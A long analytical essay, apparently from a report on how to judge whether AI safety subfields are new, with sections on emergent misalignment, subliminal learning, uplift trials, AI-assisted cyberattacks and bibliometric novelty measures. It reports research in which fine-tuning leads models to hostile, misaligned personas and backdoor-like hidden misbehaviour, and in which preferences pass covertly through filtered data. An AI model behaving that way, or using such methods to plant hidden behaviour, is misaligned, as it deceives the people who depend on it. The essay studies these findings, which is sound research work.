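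The two sides disagree most clearly about whether all harmful datasets cause misalignment through the same internal structure. Nadaf found that code shared the common directions with other subjects. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. They found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but that the direction for insecure code was nearly unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent. The two studies extracted their directions in different ways, so both sets of measurements could be right.

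Researchers agree more widely that the original model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. But Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause is still contested, because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different data, models and training methods.

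Some reported cases of emergent misalignment may not need a new explanation. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) describe a model trained on risky financial advice that offers such advice when asked "What is your wish?" They regard this as basically overfitting, meaning that the model applies its training examples too widely. They reserve the term "emergent misalignment" for a shift towards generally misaligned behaviour, such as hostility to humans on many different subjects.

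### Is surprise evidence of a new mechanism?

People can be surprised by a result because their theory ruled it out, because the theory made no prediction about it, or because nobody had worked out that the theory implied it. The theory has failed only in the first case. A survey of expectations can't separate these cases unless respondents also report which theory they used and what they think it implies.

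The theory that the model's safety training had worn away wrongly predicted that the model would stop refusing requests. The persona theory seems instead to have had an implication that people missed. Marks and colleagues don't claim that its main ideas are original, and trace them to writing from 2022. Anyone who believed then that a language model imitates the likely author of a text could have argued that training it on malicious code would make it write like a malicious author, but as far as Evans knows, nobody did.

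A successful new prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation after the event, which is easy to find. Evans's team later tested whether training could produce a misaligned persona without any bad behaviour in the data. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless, non-political facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then identified itself as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. The persona account gives reason to expect this result, unlike a theory about safety training wearing away.

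Li and colleagues' correlation predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers, but someone who knew it would still not have known that training on insecure code could lead a model to praise Nazis. It therefore doesn't show that emergent misalignment was predictable all along. The general idea behind it, that training affects similar inputs most, is much older than 2019. If an idea that general were enough to rule out novelty, hardly any failure of a trained network would be new.

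Whether the mechanism counts as new depends largely on the cutoff date. The persona ideas date from 2022, so they don't count against its novelty if the cutoff is the end of 2019. If the cutoff is the end of 2022 and the persona account is right, emergent misalignment is an overlooked consequence of an existing theory. I would call the mechanism new compared with research before 2020, with moderate confidence because the cause is still in dispute.

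### Does the earlier account predict changes with scale and training?

Evans told 80,000 Hours that insecure code affected GPT-4o much more than weaker models. He suggests that a model has to notice both the security hole and that the user did not ask for it before the data can imply anything about the assistant's character. In the 2025 talk, he reported that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gave misaligned answers considerably more often than GPT-4o. If fine-tuning wears away safety training, there is no obvious reason why stronger models would be affected more.

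Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility across their eight models and thirteen datasets. The most susceptible model had 14 billion parameters, but it also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. A 70-billion-parameter model came second, and an 8-billion model scored slightly higher than a 32-billion model from the same family. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

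These findings conflict less than they seem to. Evans's comparison concerned insecure code, where the harm is hard to spot, while most of the thirteen datasets contain cruder material. When trained on insecure code, the eight models averaged almost no misaligned answers to Betley's original questions, which fits Evans's explanation. Size may matter only when the harm in the data is subtle, but testing this would require varying subtlety and size in the same experiment.

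Changes in the training data also help distinguish between the accounts. The persona account correctly predicts that training on the same code will cause less misalignment when the user has asked for it. It less easily explains why format matters, since a malicious adviser should seem equally malicious in advice and in code. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

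Changes in behavior during training give weaker evidence. Evans reported that misaligned answers increase gradually, along with insecure code, and that the difference from the secure-code model appears very early. This is evidence against a sudden switch to a new persona, but a gradual shift is consistent with several explanations.

### Does the earlier remedy work?

The obvious remedy for damaged safety training is more good training, and at first it seemed to work well. OpenAI took the model it had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After only 120 examples, the model's measured misalignment was zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the conference version of the study, reports that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment.

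Later work found that this success was less complete than it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could look aligned on the usual questions but still misbehave when the prompt resembled the original coding data, such as when it asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

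Diluting the bad data had a similar result. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment, but differences in response length explained much of the effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment itself is more brittle than earlier work implied.

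Hsu and colleagues designed a method to limit the safety risks of fine-tuning by restricting how it can change a model. This method is a better match for the older problem. Domingues and colleagues list it among several remedies that reduce but don't eliminate emergent misalignment.

Retraining on good examples would probably suppress many kinds of bad behaviour, so we learn little about the mechanism when it works. We learn more when a remedy fails and we know why, as we do for the failure of parameterised queries against prompt injection. When retraining fails to fully remove emergent misalignment, the likely reason is that it teaches the model to behave well in some contexts and leaves the misbehaviour in place in others. The remaining failure would then resemble a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and researchers already knew about backdoors.

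The persona account also suggests its own remedy, inoculation prompting. Developers state in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that the behaviour implies nothing about the assistant's character. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this can remove misalignment on the usual questions, which supports the account. However, prompts that resembled this statement could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite.

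### Why the two tests can disagree

A subfield can study a new kind of system that fails for an old reason, or a previously unnoticed way that an old kind of system fails.

Written reasoning is a new object of study, but the mechanism behind its failures is largely old. When a reasoning trace leaves out what produced the answer, it is probably because training rewarded good answers and readable text without tying the text to the computation behind the answer. Training also failed to make that connection in earlier systems that learned to write explanations by copying human ones. When a trace has no effect on the answer, the mechanism may be new, since in Camburu's explain-first design the answer had to come from the text.

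Subliminal learning is a new mechanism in an old object of study. The object is a "student" network trained on the output of a "teacher" network. This technique, called distillation, was well established by 2019. In the experiment that Evans describes to 80,000 Hours, the researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers with a possible link to owls and trained a student on the rest. The student then preferred owls about 60 per cent of the time.

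Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model trained on numbers generated by another model can acquire that model's preference. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model, and a Llama model trained on a GPT model's numbers did not acquire the preference. If the numbers carried a hidden meaning, the Llama model should have picked it up too, since both models had read much the same text. The content of the training data therefore doesn't explain the effect. Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small, simple classifier. Researchers could have built such a network long before 2019, so only the failure mechanism was new, not the object of study.

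## Testing for new methods, new practitioners and new stakes

A subfield can be new in its methods, practitioners or stakes even if it studies an old object that fails for an old reason. Claims of such novelty are easy to overstate, because nearly all fields borrow methods from others and funding applicants almost always describe their problem as urgent.

### The method test

The method test applies the standard technique from the comparison literature to the new problem, exactly as the older field would. The technique may work unchanged, as survey sampling does for estimating how many students use a chatbot. It may work only after being adapted, or it may fail, as parameterised queries do against prompt injection.

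A subfield has a weaker claim to being new if existing techniques work in it unchanged, and a stronger one if they fail and researchers have since developed others. Most cases lie in between, so the verdict usually depends on how much the techniques had to be adapted.

### Example: randomised trials of AI assistance

Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot would help a beginner carry out a laboratory procedure that could be misused. Testing the chatbot alone can't settle this, because a chatbot that answers test questions correctly may still explain the procedure badly, and a beginner may misunderstand a good explanation. Researchers therefore run human uplift studies, in which they give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the chatbot, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already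 be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

Uplift studies use an old design, the randomized controlled trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on established traditions of such trials in software engineering, economics, health sciences and psychology. Medical researchers have also applied the design to AI. CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting medical trials, gained an AI version in 2020 with 14 extra items, such as which version of the algorithm the trial used. A guideline for evaluating computer systems in healthcare dates from 2009. The comparison literature should include this medical work, because comparing uplift studies only with drug trials would make them look more original than they are.

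Uplift studies do differ in some ways. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The interviewees described models that change quickly, participants whose skill with AI varies and keeps improving, and settings where it is hard to control who uses which tools.

The control group is supposed to work without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. They may also come across AI-written text through an ordinary search engine. An experimental drug is harder to get outside a trial. Suppose that AI raises the average score by 20 points and that 30 per cent of the control group secretly use it, with the same benefit. The control group's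 average rises by 6 points, so the trial finds an effect of only 14 points.

If the true effect is τ and a share c of the control group uses AI, the trial measures (1 − c)τ. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so at c = 0.3 the trial needs about twice as many participants. In a safety trial the error is also dangerous, because it understates how useful the model would be to someone planning harm.

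*Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines for dealing with such difficulties. The table shows where some of the main repairs come from.

| Difficulty | Repair | Is the repair new? |
|---|---|---|
| Control participants use AI anyway | Monitor whether people follow their instructions | No, trials have long monitored compliance |
| Colleagues share what the AI told them | Randomise whole teams or classes | No, this is a standard design |
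| Scores reward speed or fluent writing instead of skill | Choose measures that capture the skill | No, psychologists worked on this in the 1950s |
| The developer updates the model during the trial | Fix the model version and record it | Partly, since most trial standards assume that the treatment stays the same |
| Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model | Keep prompts, settings and logs | Partly, since older rules on openness assume access to the model and its data |

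Four of the five principles behind the guidelines come from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and the fifth adapts existing guidelines on open science. The guidelines accept a novel causal claim only if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would arise less than once in 200 trials when AI had no effect. This strict threshold also comes from earlier work, a 2018 proposal unrelated to AI safety.

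*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that established statistical methods are wrong for uplift studies. After running volunteers through a draft protocol to see where problems would arise, the team concluded that these studies should not aim for statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) or for any formal hypothesis test. They recommend describing in detail how AI changes what people do, using both measurements and observation. They argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

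*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite view, that uplift results must establish cause because they feed into decisions on deployment and safety thresholds. The two positions differ mostly about what the studies are for. If a developer has promised to hold back any model that passes a certain threshold, someone has to decide whether a model has passed it, and a rich description won't be enough. Detailed observation of people at work is also an established method in the social sciences. Giving up hypothesis tests for it would therefore replace one established method with another, which is weak evidence that uplift research needs new methods.

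### How much adaptation should count

One objection to the method test is that fields borrow almost all their methods. Software engineers, economists, doctors and psychologists all run randomised trials, for example. Requiring wholly original techniques would therefore leave hardly any new subfields, but accepting any adaptation would let every subfield pass, because even a routine study needs its own questionnaire and sample size.

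A reasonable rule is to count an adaptation as new only if it is missing from the older field's literature and an expert from that field, following its best current guidance, would reach a wrong conclusion without it. Checking the literature matters because an individual expert may have forgotten something that the textbooks cover.

Randomising whole teams fails this rule, since trial specialists already know when to do it. Recording the model version comes closer to passing, because a researcher who assumed the treatment was stable might report the average effect of two different models as the effect of one. However, the AI version of CONSORT already covers version recording. That adaptation is recent, having appeared after the end-of-2019 cutoff, but medical researchers made it before AI safety researchers needed it.

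A harder problem is that the results go out of date. A ten-year-old drug trial is still informative about the same drug, but a chatbot trial may have tested a model that its developer has withdrawn, on users who have since become more skilled. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND's page on the interview study, mentions standard task libraries and evaluation infrastructure that tracks versions, which could let researchers repeat one trial on each new model. If they could then predict the effect of a model not yet tested on people, uplift research would have a method that older trials lacked. For now it gets a partial pass at most, and the verdict profile should list it as "adapted" and name the part that changed.

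### The practitioner test

Workshops, training programmes, specialised job titles and shared authorship are all signs that a group has formed, but some are better evidence than others. A few enthusiasts can organise one workshop in a couple of months, so it matters more whether people return for a second and third. A training programme requires skills to teach and people willing to supervise. An employer that advertises for a specialist is willing to pay for the specialty, but job titles follow fashion, and two companies may use different titles for the same work.

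Uplift research shows some of these signs. *Principles and Guidelines* was part of the second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, held at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026. The paper's contributors met through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentored training scheme. The interview study by Paskov and colleagues has ten authors from seven institutions. But the workshop and the training scheme cover much more than uplift trials, so they are better evidence of a community in AI safety or AI governance as a whole.

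The people involved also use the word "uplift" for different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has framed uplift studies around help for people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model, with no human participants. Because these groups have not yet agreed on what they are measuring, they probably do not form a settled subfield.

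Who does the work may be another clue. Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) reports on a study of 1.5 million articles in 175 fields of physics, mathematics and computer science. Small interdisciplinary teams of early-career researchers were typical in the early stages of a field, and large specialised teams became more important later. This tendency across many fields can support a verdict on a single field but not decide it, because a small team of doctoral students may just as easily be starting work in an old area.

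### When co-authors join into one network

The physicist Luís Bettencourt and the historian of science David Kaiser proposed a sharper sign, based on which researchers write papers together. In a 2009 study with Jasleen Kaur, they mapped eight scientific fields from their beginnings to maturity as networks, linking any two people who had written a paper together. Each network started as small, disconnected clusters. As the field developed, the largest cluster grew from a small fraction of the network to include most of its authors and links.

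In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Bettencourt and Kaiser compared the formation of a scientific field to percolation, the process by which separate pools in a porous material suddenly join up. They found evidence that fields approach this transition in the same way despite differences in subject, growth rate and collaboration size. They interpret the transition as the moment when shared concepts and techniques let people across the field exchange ideas and work together.

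A simple random network, which is not their own model, shows why the change can be abrupt. Imagine 200 research groups of equal size, and suppose that joint papers link pairs of groups at random. If each group has c links on average, the share S of groups in the largest cluster is roughly given by

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

because a group stays outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. When c is below 1, the only solution is S = 0, which means that no cluster holds a substantial share. With 200 groups, that is the situation until they have written about 100 joint papers. About 140 joint papers bring half the groups into one cluster, and 200 bring in 80 per cent. Doubling the number of joint papers is therefore enough to turn scattered groups into a connected field. Real researchers don't choose collaborators at random, so nobody should use these numbers as a threshold for AI safety.

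It helps to build a named subfield's coauthorship network only from papers on the subfield's own topic. Many AI researchers have already written papers together on other subjects, so a network built from all their work would mostly show that machine learning is a connected field. It also helps to watch for very long author lists, because one paper by 60 people at a single company links all 60 to each other without linking the company to anyone else.

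The network may also settle into two large clusters under one name, in which case the name may cover two communities, as "interpretability" does.

### Communities that form by not reading

A group of researchers can have its own workshops, vocabulary and citations because its members have never read the older work. That group would easily pass the practitioner test, while a group that cites its predecessors and invites them to collaborate would look less separate and might fail. The test can therefore favor isolated groups, which are the most likely to commit the jangle fallacy and repeat old experiments under new names.

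Co-authorship can't reveal this problem because it shows who worked together, not whose ideas they used. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) trace ideas through words instead. They extracted 2,000 characteristic terms from about 200,000 articles related to embryology from 1990 to 2010, and defined a field as a set of terms that tend to appear in the same articles. For each field, they looked for the earlier field or combination of fields with the most similar terms.

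One method measures the similarity of two sets of terms by dividing the number of terms they share by the number of distinct terms across both. In one illustration, a new field scores 2/8 against one earlier field and 3/6 against another, but 5/7 against the two combined, so it most likely came from a merger of the two. This method could show that a community inherited its problem from an older community even if no author belonged to both.

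This test works only if the newcomers keep some of the older field's terms. If they rename everything, their field appears to have no predecessors, and the test misses the relabelling a sceptic wants to catch. Someone still has to search for the older terms and read the results.

The practitioner test is worth keeping if it comes with a check on what the group has read. One way to check is to take the subfield's ten most cited papers and find the closest earlier result for each. Where a paper does not cite that result, the assessor can judge whether knowing about it would have changed the experiment or made it unnecessary. If the answer is often yes, the verdict profile should record a separate community that does not know its own background. A group that has read its predecessors and still works differently is much better evidence of a new subfield. Uplift researchers do well on this check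 because *Principles and Guidelines* openly takes most of its ideas from older trial traditions, though a citation count would make them look less distinct for the same reason.

### The stakes test

A failure can cause much more harm of the same kind, as when a fraud that once caught 1,000 people a day catches 100,000. A harm becomes different in kind when it takes away something that earlier ways of coping relied on, such as time to react or the possibility of recovery. This line is often hard to draw, because a large enough increase in speed or scale can itself leave people without time to react.

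AI-assisted cyberattacks are a good test case because the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, directly addressed whether they are new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency announced a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The AI agents were simply faster, more thorough, cheaper to run and more persistent than people working without them. Microsoft also found that the most prominent of these tools relies on existing techniques, according to *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026).

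The NCSC had also expected something like this. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the agency's earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new types of attack. Because the older account predicted this rise, the rise is poor evidence of a new kind of threat. In November, the agency thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

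A week later, AISI published a result that seemed to suggest the opposite. It had asked two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier test.

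The test favoured the attacking models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the result is a large advance on what models could do in the spring.

AISI's finding is consistent with the NCSC's November statement. The NCSC was describing real attacks, many of which used cheap open models, while AISI was testing some of the strongest models available. They also used different baselines for "new". AISI compared the behaviour with that of earlier models, but human security researchers have long formed hypotheses about networks and built tools to test them. The harm to the company under attack is still that an intruder controls its network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the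 NCSC's response to the test, in which its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the necessary defences already exist and that "What is new is the urgency" of putting them in place.

### Should higher stakes count as newness?

The best argument for counting stakes is that they can lower the failure rate people can tolerate, possibly below what existing methods can achieve. Suppose a defence fails once in every 10,000 attempts and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If cheap AI agents make 100,000 attempts, at least one is almost certain to get through. Bringing the chance back down to 1 per cent would require a defence that fails only about once in 10 million attempts.

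Checking the defence becomes harder too. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p attempts without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 attempts, which a computer may manage in an afternoon. For one in 10 million, it means 30 million attempts, and if each takes a minute of expensive computation, nobody will run them. Researchers who need the lower rate would then have to change their method and rely on something like a mathematical proof or a design that rules the failure out.

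Something similar could happen with repairs. After the AISI test, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A company whose staff test each software update for a week before installing it probably can't meet that target by working harder, and may have to automate the job.

The case against is that a subfield can become more important without becoming new. If higher stakes were enough, every improvement in AI models would make most of AI safety new again, including areas where the problems and methods had stayed the same. Stakes also often depend on forecasts, and some of the forecasters need money for the area concerned. The cybersecurity example also supports this side, since Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new even though the threat had grown considerably.

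Higher stakes alone should not make a subfield new. If they have forced researchers to develop a new method, the method test will already show it. Higher stakes may still be an excellent reason to fund work that isn't new. For example, a government can pay to replace old, insecure systems because the need is urgent, without anyone having to claim that replacing them is a new field of research.

The verdict profile should still list the stakes result separately, because it shows where existing methods are likely to come under strain next. For AI-assisted attacks at the end of 2026, the entry should read "much larger, same kind". It should also be dated, because Haigh expects openly available models to match the two Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027, and the entry would have to change if even well-run organisations then had no time to react.

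## Measuring newness from publication records

Applying the five tests to a single subfield means reading dozens of papers, which nobody can do for every named area of research. Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have tried to identify new topics automatically from dates, titles, abstracts and reference lists. Their measures are fair evidence that an area is growing and that a community has formed, but much weaker evidence that a problem is new, because a database doesn't record the citations that researchers should have made but didn't.

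### Grouping papers into topics

Publication databases rarely come sorted into topics as narrow as a subfield, so the analyst has to form the groups first. Most do it from citations. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) lists three ways to link a pair of papers:

- **Direct citation:** one paper cites the other.
- **Co-citation:** a later paper cites both.
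- **Bibliographic coupling:** both cite the same earlier paper.

A clustering algorithm then looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. In 2012 Waltman and Van Eck used 97 million direct citations to group 10 million papers this way. The earlier problem of choosing a level of detail remains, because the analyst has to set a number in the program that controls how fine the groups are.

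Co-citation suits older papers but leaves out recent ones that nobody has cited yet, which is a serious drawback for finding new topics. Klavans and Boyack compared all three methods in 2017, using papers with long reference lists as their standard, and found that direct citation grouped papers best.

The alternative is to group papers by their words. Topic modelling finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each paper as a mixture of those sets. A newer technique uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

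Citations can link papers that use different words for the same problem, but only if someone noticed the connection. Similar wording can link papers even when their authors have never heard of each other. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) acknowledges that any map of science loses information, and uses the subject headings of medical papers to study which topics each kind of link captures better. Anyone looking for relabelled research needs both kinds, because such research may not cite the earlier work on the same problem.

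### Wang's criteria for an emerging topic

Wang's *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017) defines an emerging topic by four conditions that a computer can check. In the table, P(t) is the number of papers a topic produces per year, averaged over three years so that one unusual year matters less. The analyst chooses the four thresholds.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
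| Fast growth | r = P(t + Δt) / P(t) is at least r_min |
| Radical novelty | P(t) is at most p_max |
| Scientific impact | The citations that the topic's papers receive are at least c_min |
| Coherence | h = citations within the group / papers in the group is at least h_min |

A topic counts as emerging only if it meets the conditions for growth, novelty and impact at the same time. It can emerge more than once if it meets them again later.

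Wang applied the criteria to research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The three-year average was 39 papers for 2005 and 203 for 2007, so the growth ratio over those two years was

r = 203 / 39 ≈ 5.2

Graphene counts as emerging if r_min is 5 but not if it is 10. The group of graphene papers easily looks coherent, with 231,995 internal citations, or about 21 per paper. Those figures imply roughly 11,000 papers.

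A ratio also favours very small topics, since a rise from 2 papers to 10 gives almost the same growth as graphene's. One purpose of the citation and coherence thresholds is to exclude such cases.

Wang then applied the criteria to about 10,000 topics. One choice of thresholds produced 16 emerging topics and another produced 15, with 12 on both lists. Both settings were strict, passing fewer than one topic in 600. But of the 19 topics on either list, seven qualified under only one setting. An analyst who reports that a subfield "is emerging" should therefore give the thresholds and say whether slightly different ones would change the result.

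Wang's criteria adapt Rotolo and colleagues' five attributes of emerging technologies, but drop uncertainty and narrow impact to citations. The definition of novelty changed the most. Rotolo and colleagues defined it as a different basic principle or a new use, whereas Wang requires only that the topic began with few papers.

### The four-part definition used in FUSE

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), whose research teams developed partly automated ways to spot emerging technologies in papers and patents. *A Measure of Staying Power* (Carley, Newman and colleagues, 2017) gives the programme's definition, which has four parts: novelty, persistence, community and growth. Growth is also on Wang's list, and community is close to Wang's coherence. FUSE adds persistence but doesn't require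 that anyone cite the work.

Carley and colleagues apply the definition to terms found in titles and abstracts, whereas Wang applies the criteria to groups of papers. Their software compares a base period with the years that follow. By default, a term must meet these conditions, among others:

- It appears in at least seven papers in the later years, and in at least three of those years.
- It appears in at least twice as many papers in the later years as in the base period.
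- It appears in no more than 15 per cent of the papers from the base period.

Carley and colleagues tried this on research into dye-sensitised solar cells from 1991 to 2014, which they divided into 15 overlapping ten-year periods. Of the terms that qualified as emerging, 57 per cent did so in only one period. Some of these may have first qualified in the last period, so they had no chance to qualify again. Even so, the figure is a good reason to wait before treating a fashionable phrase as a subfield.

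Requiring a term to persist helps exclude passing fashions, but not old problems that have been relabelled. Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, explain that the scoring counts a term as novel if it appears rarely in the base period. A phrase coined last year has a frequency of zero in any earlier period, whatever it refers to. If researchers keep using a new name for an old problem, and more of them adopt it each year, the name will also meet the growth and persistence criteria.

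### Measuring the novelty of a single paper

Other measures score individual papers, and an analyst can average them over a subfield. One family looks for unusual combinations of references, on the theory that new ideas come from joining things that people had kept apart. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) sets out a version that starts with pairs of journals. For each pair, it compares how often papers cite the two journals together with how often they would do so by chance:

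commonness = (pairs joining i and j × all pairs) / (pairs that include i × pairs that include j)

Suppose the reference lists in one year contain a million journal pairs, with journal i appearing in 10,000 of them and journal j in 2,000. The two journals would be expected to appear together 20 times by chance. If they appear together twice, their commonness is 2/20, or 0.1. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of commonness across all the pairs in its reference list, so it depends on the paper's more unusual pairs.

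Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, compared such scores with what authors reported about 2,226 of their own papers. Rare combinations of journals were not detectably linked to authors reporting that nobody was actively debating the topic when the paper appeared (odds ratios of 0.955 and 0.975 for two versions of the measure, where 1 means no link). The distance between a paper's text and earlier papers did better, but its odds ratio of 1.18 is still a weak signal. One version of the journal measure was linked to authors' reports of novelty in general, so it probably detects something other than new topics.

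Authors may overrate their own work, fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and computer science was not among the fields analysed. But *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) also found that a text-based measure agreed better with experts' labels than a reference-based one, possibly because citing distant journals often just means working across disciplines. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) list this overlap as a limitation in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*. An AI safety paper that cites both psychology and computer security could score highly on a reference-based measure even if psychologists answered its question long ago.

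The disruption index uses later citations instead. If people cite a paper without citing the work it built on, the paper may have replaced that work. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is the most disruptive.

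Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index detects a change in whom people cite, which can happen for many reasons. An article can score 0.33 on the basis of only three later papers, two that cite it alone and one that also cites its references. They also reanalysed data from a study that linked disruption to younger researchers. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their articles, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. The top-ranked countries mostly had small or poorly funded research systems. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors there may be citing local work instead of internationally known work, which need not involve any new idea.

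Holst and colleagues found a further problem with papers for which a database lists no references. B and R are then zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. They looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 had references in the original document. They argued that these entries explain a widely reported decline in disruptive science since 1945. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline they had reported persists without those entries, and that the critics' data included editorials and children's books. Regardless of who is right about the trend, a missing reference can still make a paper look more disruptive, whether the database lost it or the author never included it.

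### How missing citations make old work look new

In Wang's criteria, "novelty" means only that a topic began with few papers. Citations determine which papers are clustered into a topic, so a group of researchers that does not cite its predecessors gets its own cluster, with a recent starting date and hardly any early papers.

Suppose an older line of research produces a steady 100 papers a year, and newcomers take up the same problem under a new name. The newcomers publish 10 papers a year at first and 60 a year two years later, and they cite one another but never the older work. The table shows the result of applying the growth criterion to their papers, with and without citations to the older work.

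| | Papers a year at the start | Two years later | Growth ratio | Emerging at a threshold of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers do not cite the older work, so they form a separate cluster | 10 | 60 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Newcomers cite the older work, so the clusters merge | 110 | 160 | 1.5 | No |

The research is the same in both rows. Failing to cite older work also raises the newcomers' coherence score. If each of their papers cites eight others from the group, h is 8. If half of those citations went to older papers instead, h for the newcomers alone would fall to 4. The measure therefore fails where relabelling is worst, because the group that knows least about its own background scores best.

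The disruption index (D) has the same fault. For example, ten later papers might cite a new paper, with six of them also citing an older paper on the same problem, while 20 others cite only the older one. If the new paper's only reference is to the older paper, D is (4 − 6) / 30, or about −0.07. If the new paper omits that reference, D is 10 / 10, or 1, the highest possible score.

Switching to another kind of citation link helps only a little. Bibliographic coupling links papers that share references, but an old paper's references are older still, and newcomers who read recent work are unlikely to cite them. Co-citation links papers that are cited together, so it can connect the old and new papers once somebody writes a survey that cites both, but that may take years.

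Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper on plant hybrids laid the groundwork for genetics. *Identification of Emerging Scientific Topics in Bibliometric Databases* (Mund, 2014) recounts that other scientists ignored it almost completely for 35 years, until three researchers independently rediscovered the findings. Mund uses the case to argue that an important topic can emerge without attracting citations. The case also shows that citations can misdate a topic, since citation records would put its start a generation too late if nobody had traced the findings back to Mendel.

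Citation data can also miss a new subfield, so a negative result doesn't prove that the subfield is old. If researchers carefully cite an older field, their papers may end up in its cluster even if their problem is new, and a growth ratio for the whole cluster would then hide them.

### Comparing new papers with older papers they do not cite

The text of papers can supply some of the missing links. The steps below extend the practitioner test's check on what a group has read. They use any comparison literatures found by searching with older fields' terms.

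1. Take the new group's ten most cited papers.
2. Collect papers from before the cutoff date in each older literature, and set aside any that the new papers cite.
3. In the new papers' abstracts, replace the subfield's own name and its AI terms with plain descriptions. Then use embeddings to rank the older papers by similarity.
4. Read about 20 of the nearest papers from each older literature, and note any that address the same problem.
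5. Where there is a match, add the older line of research to the topic and calculate the growth ratio again.

If the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, as in the example, the apparent newness came from the reference lists. It also helps to rank the older papers that the new group cites. If some uncited papers are closer in content to the new group's work than most of the cited ones, the omission probably matters.

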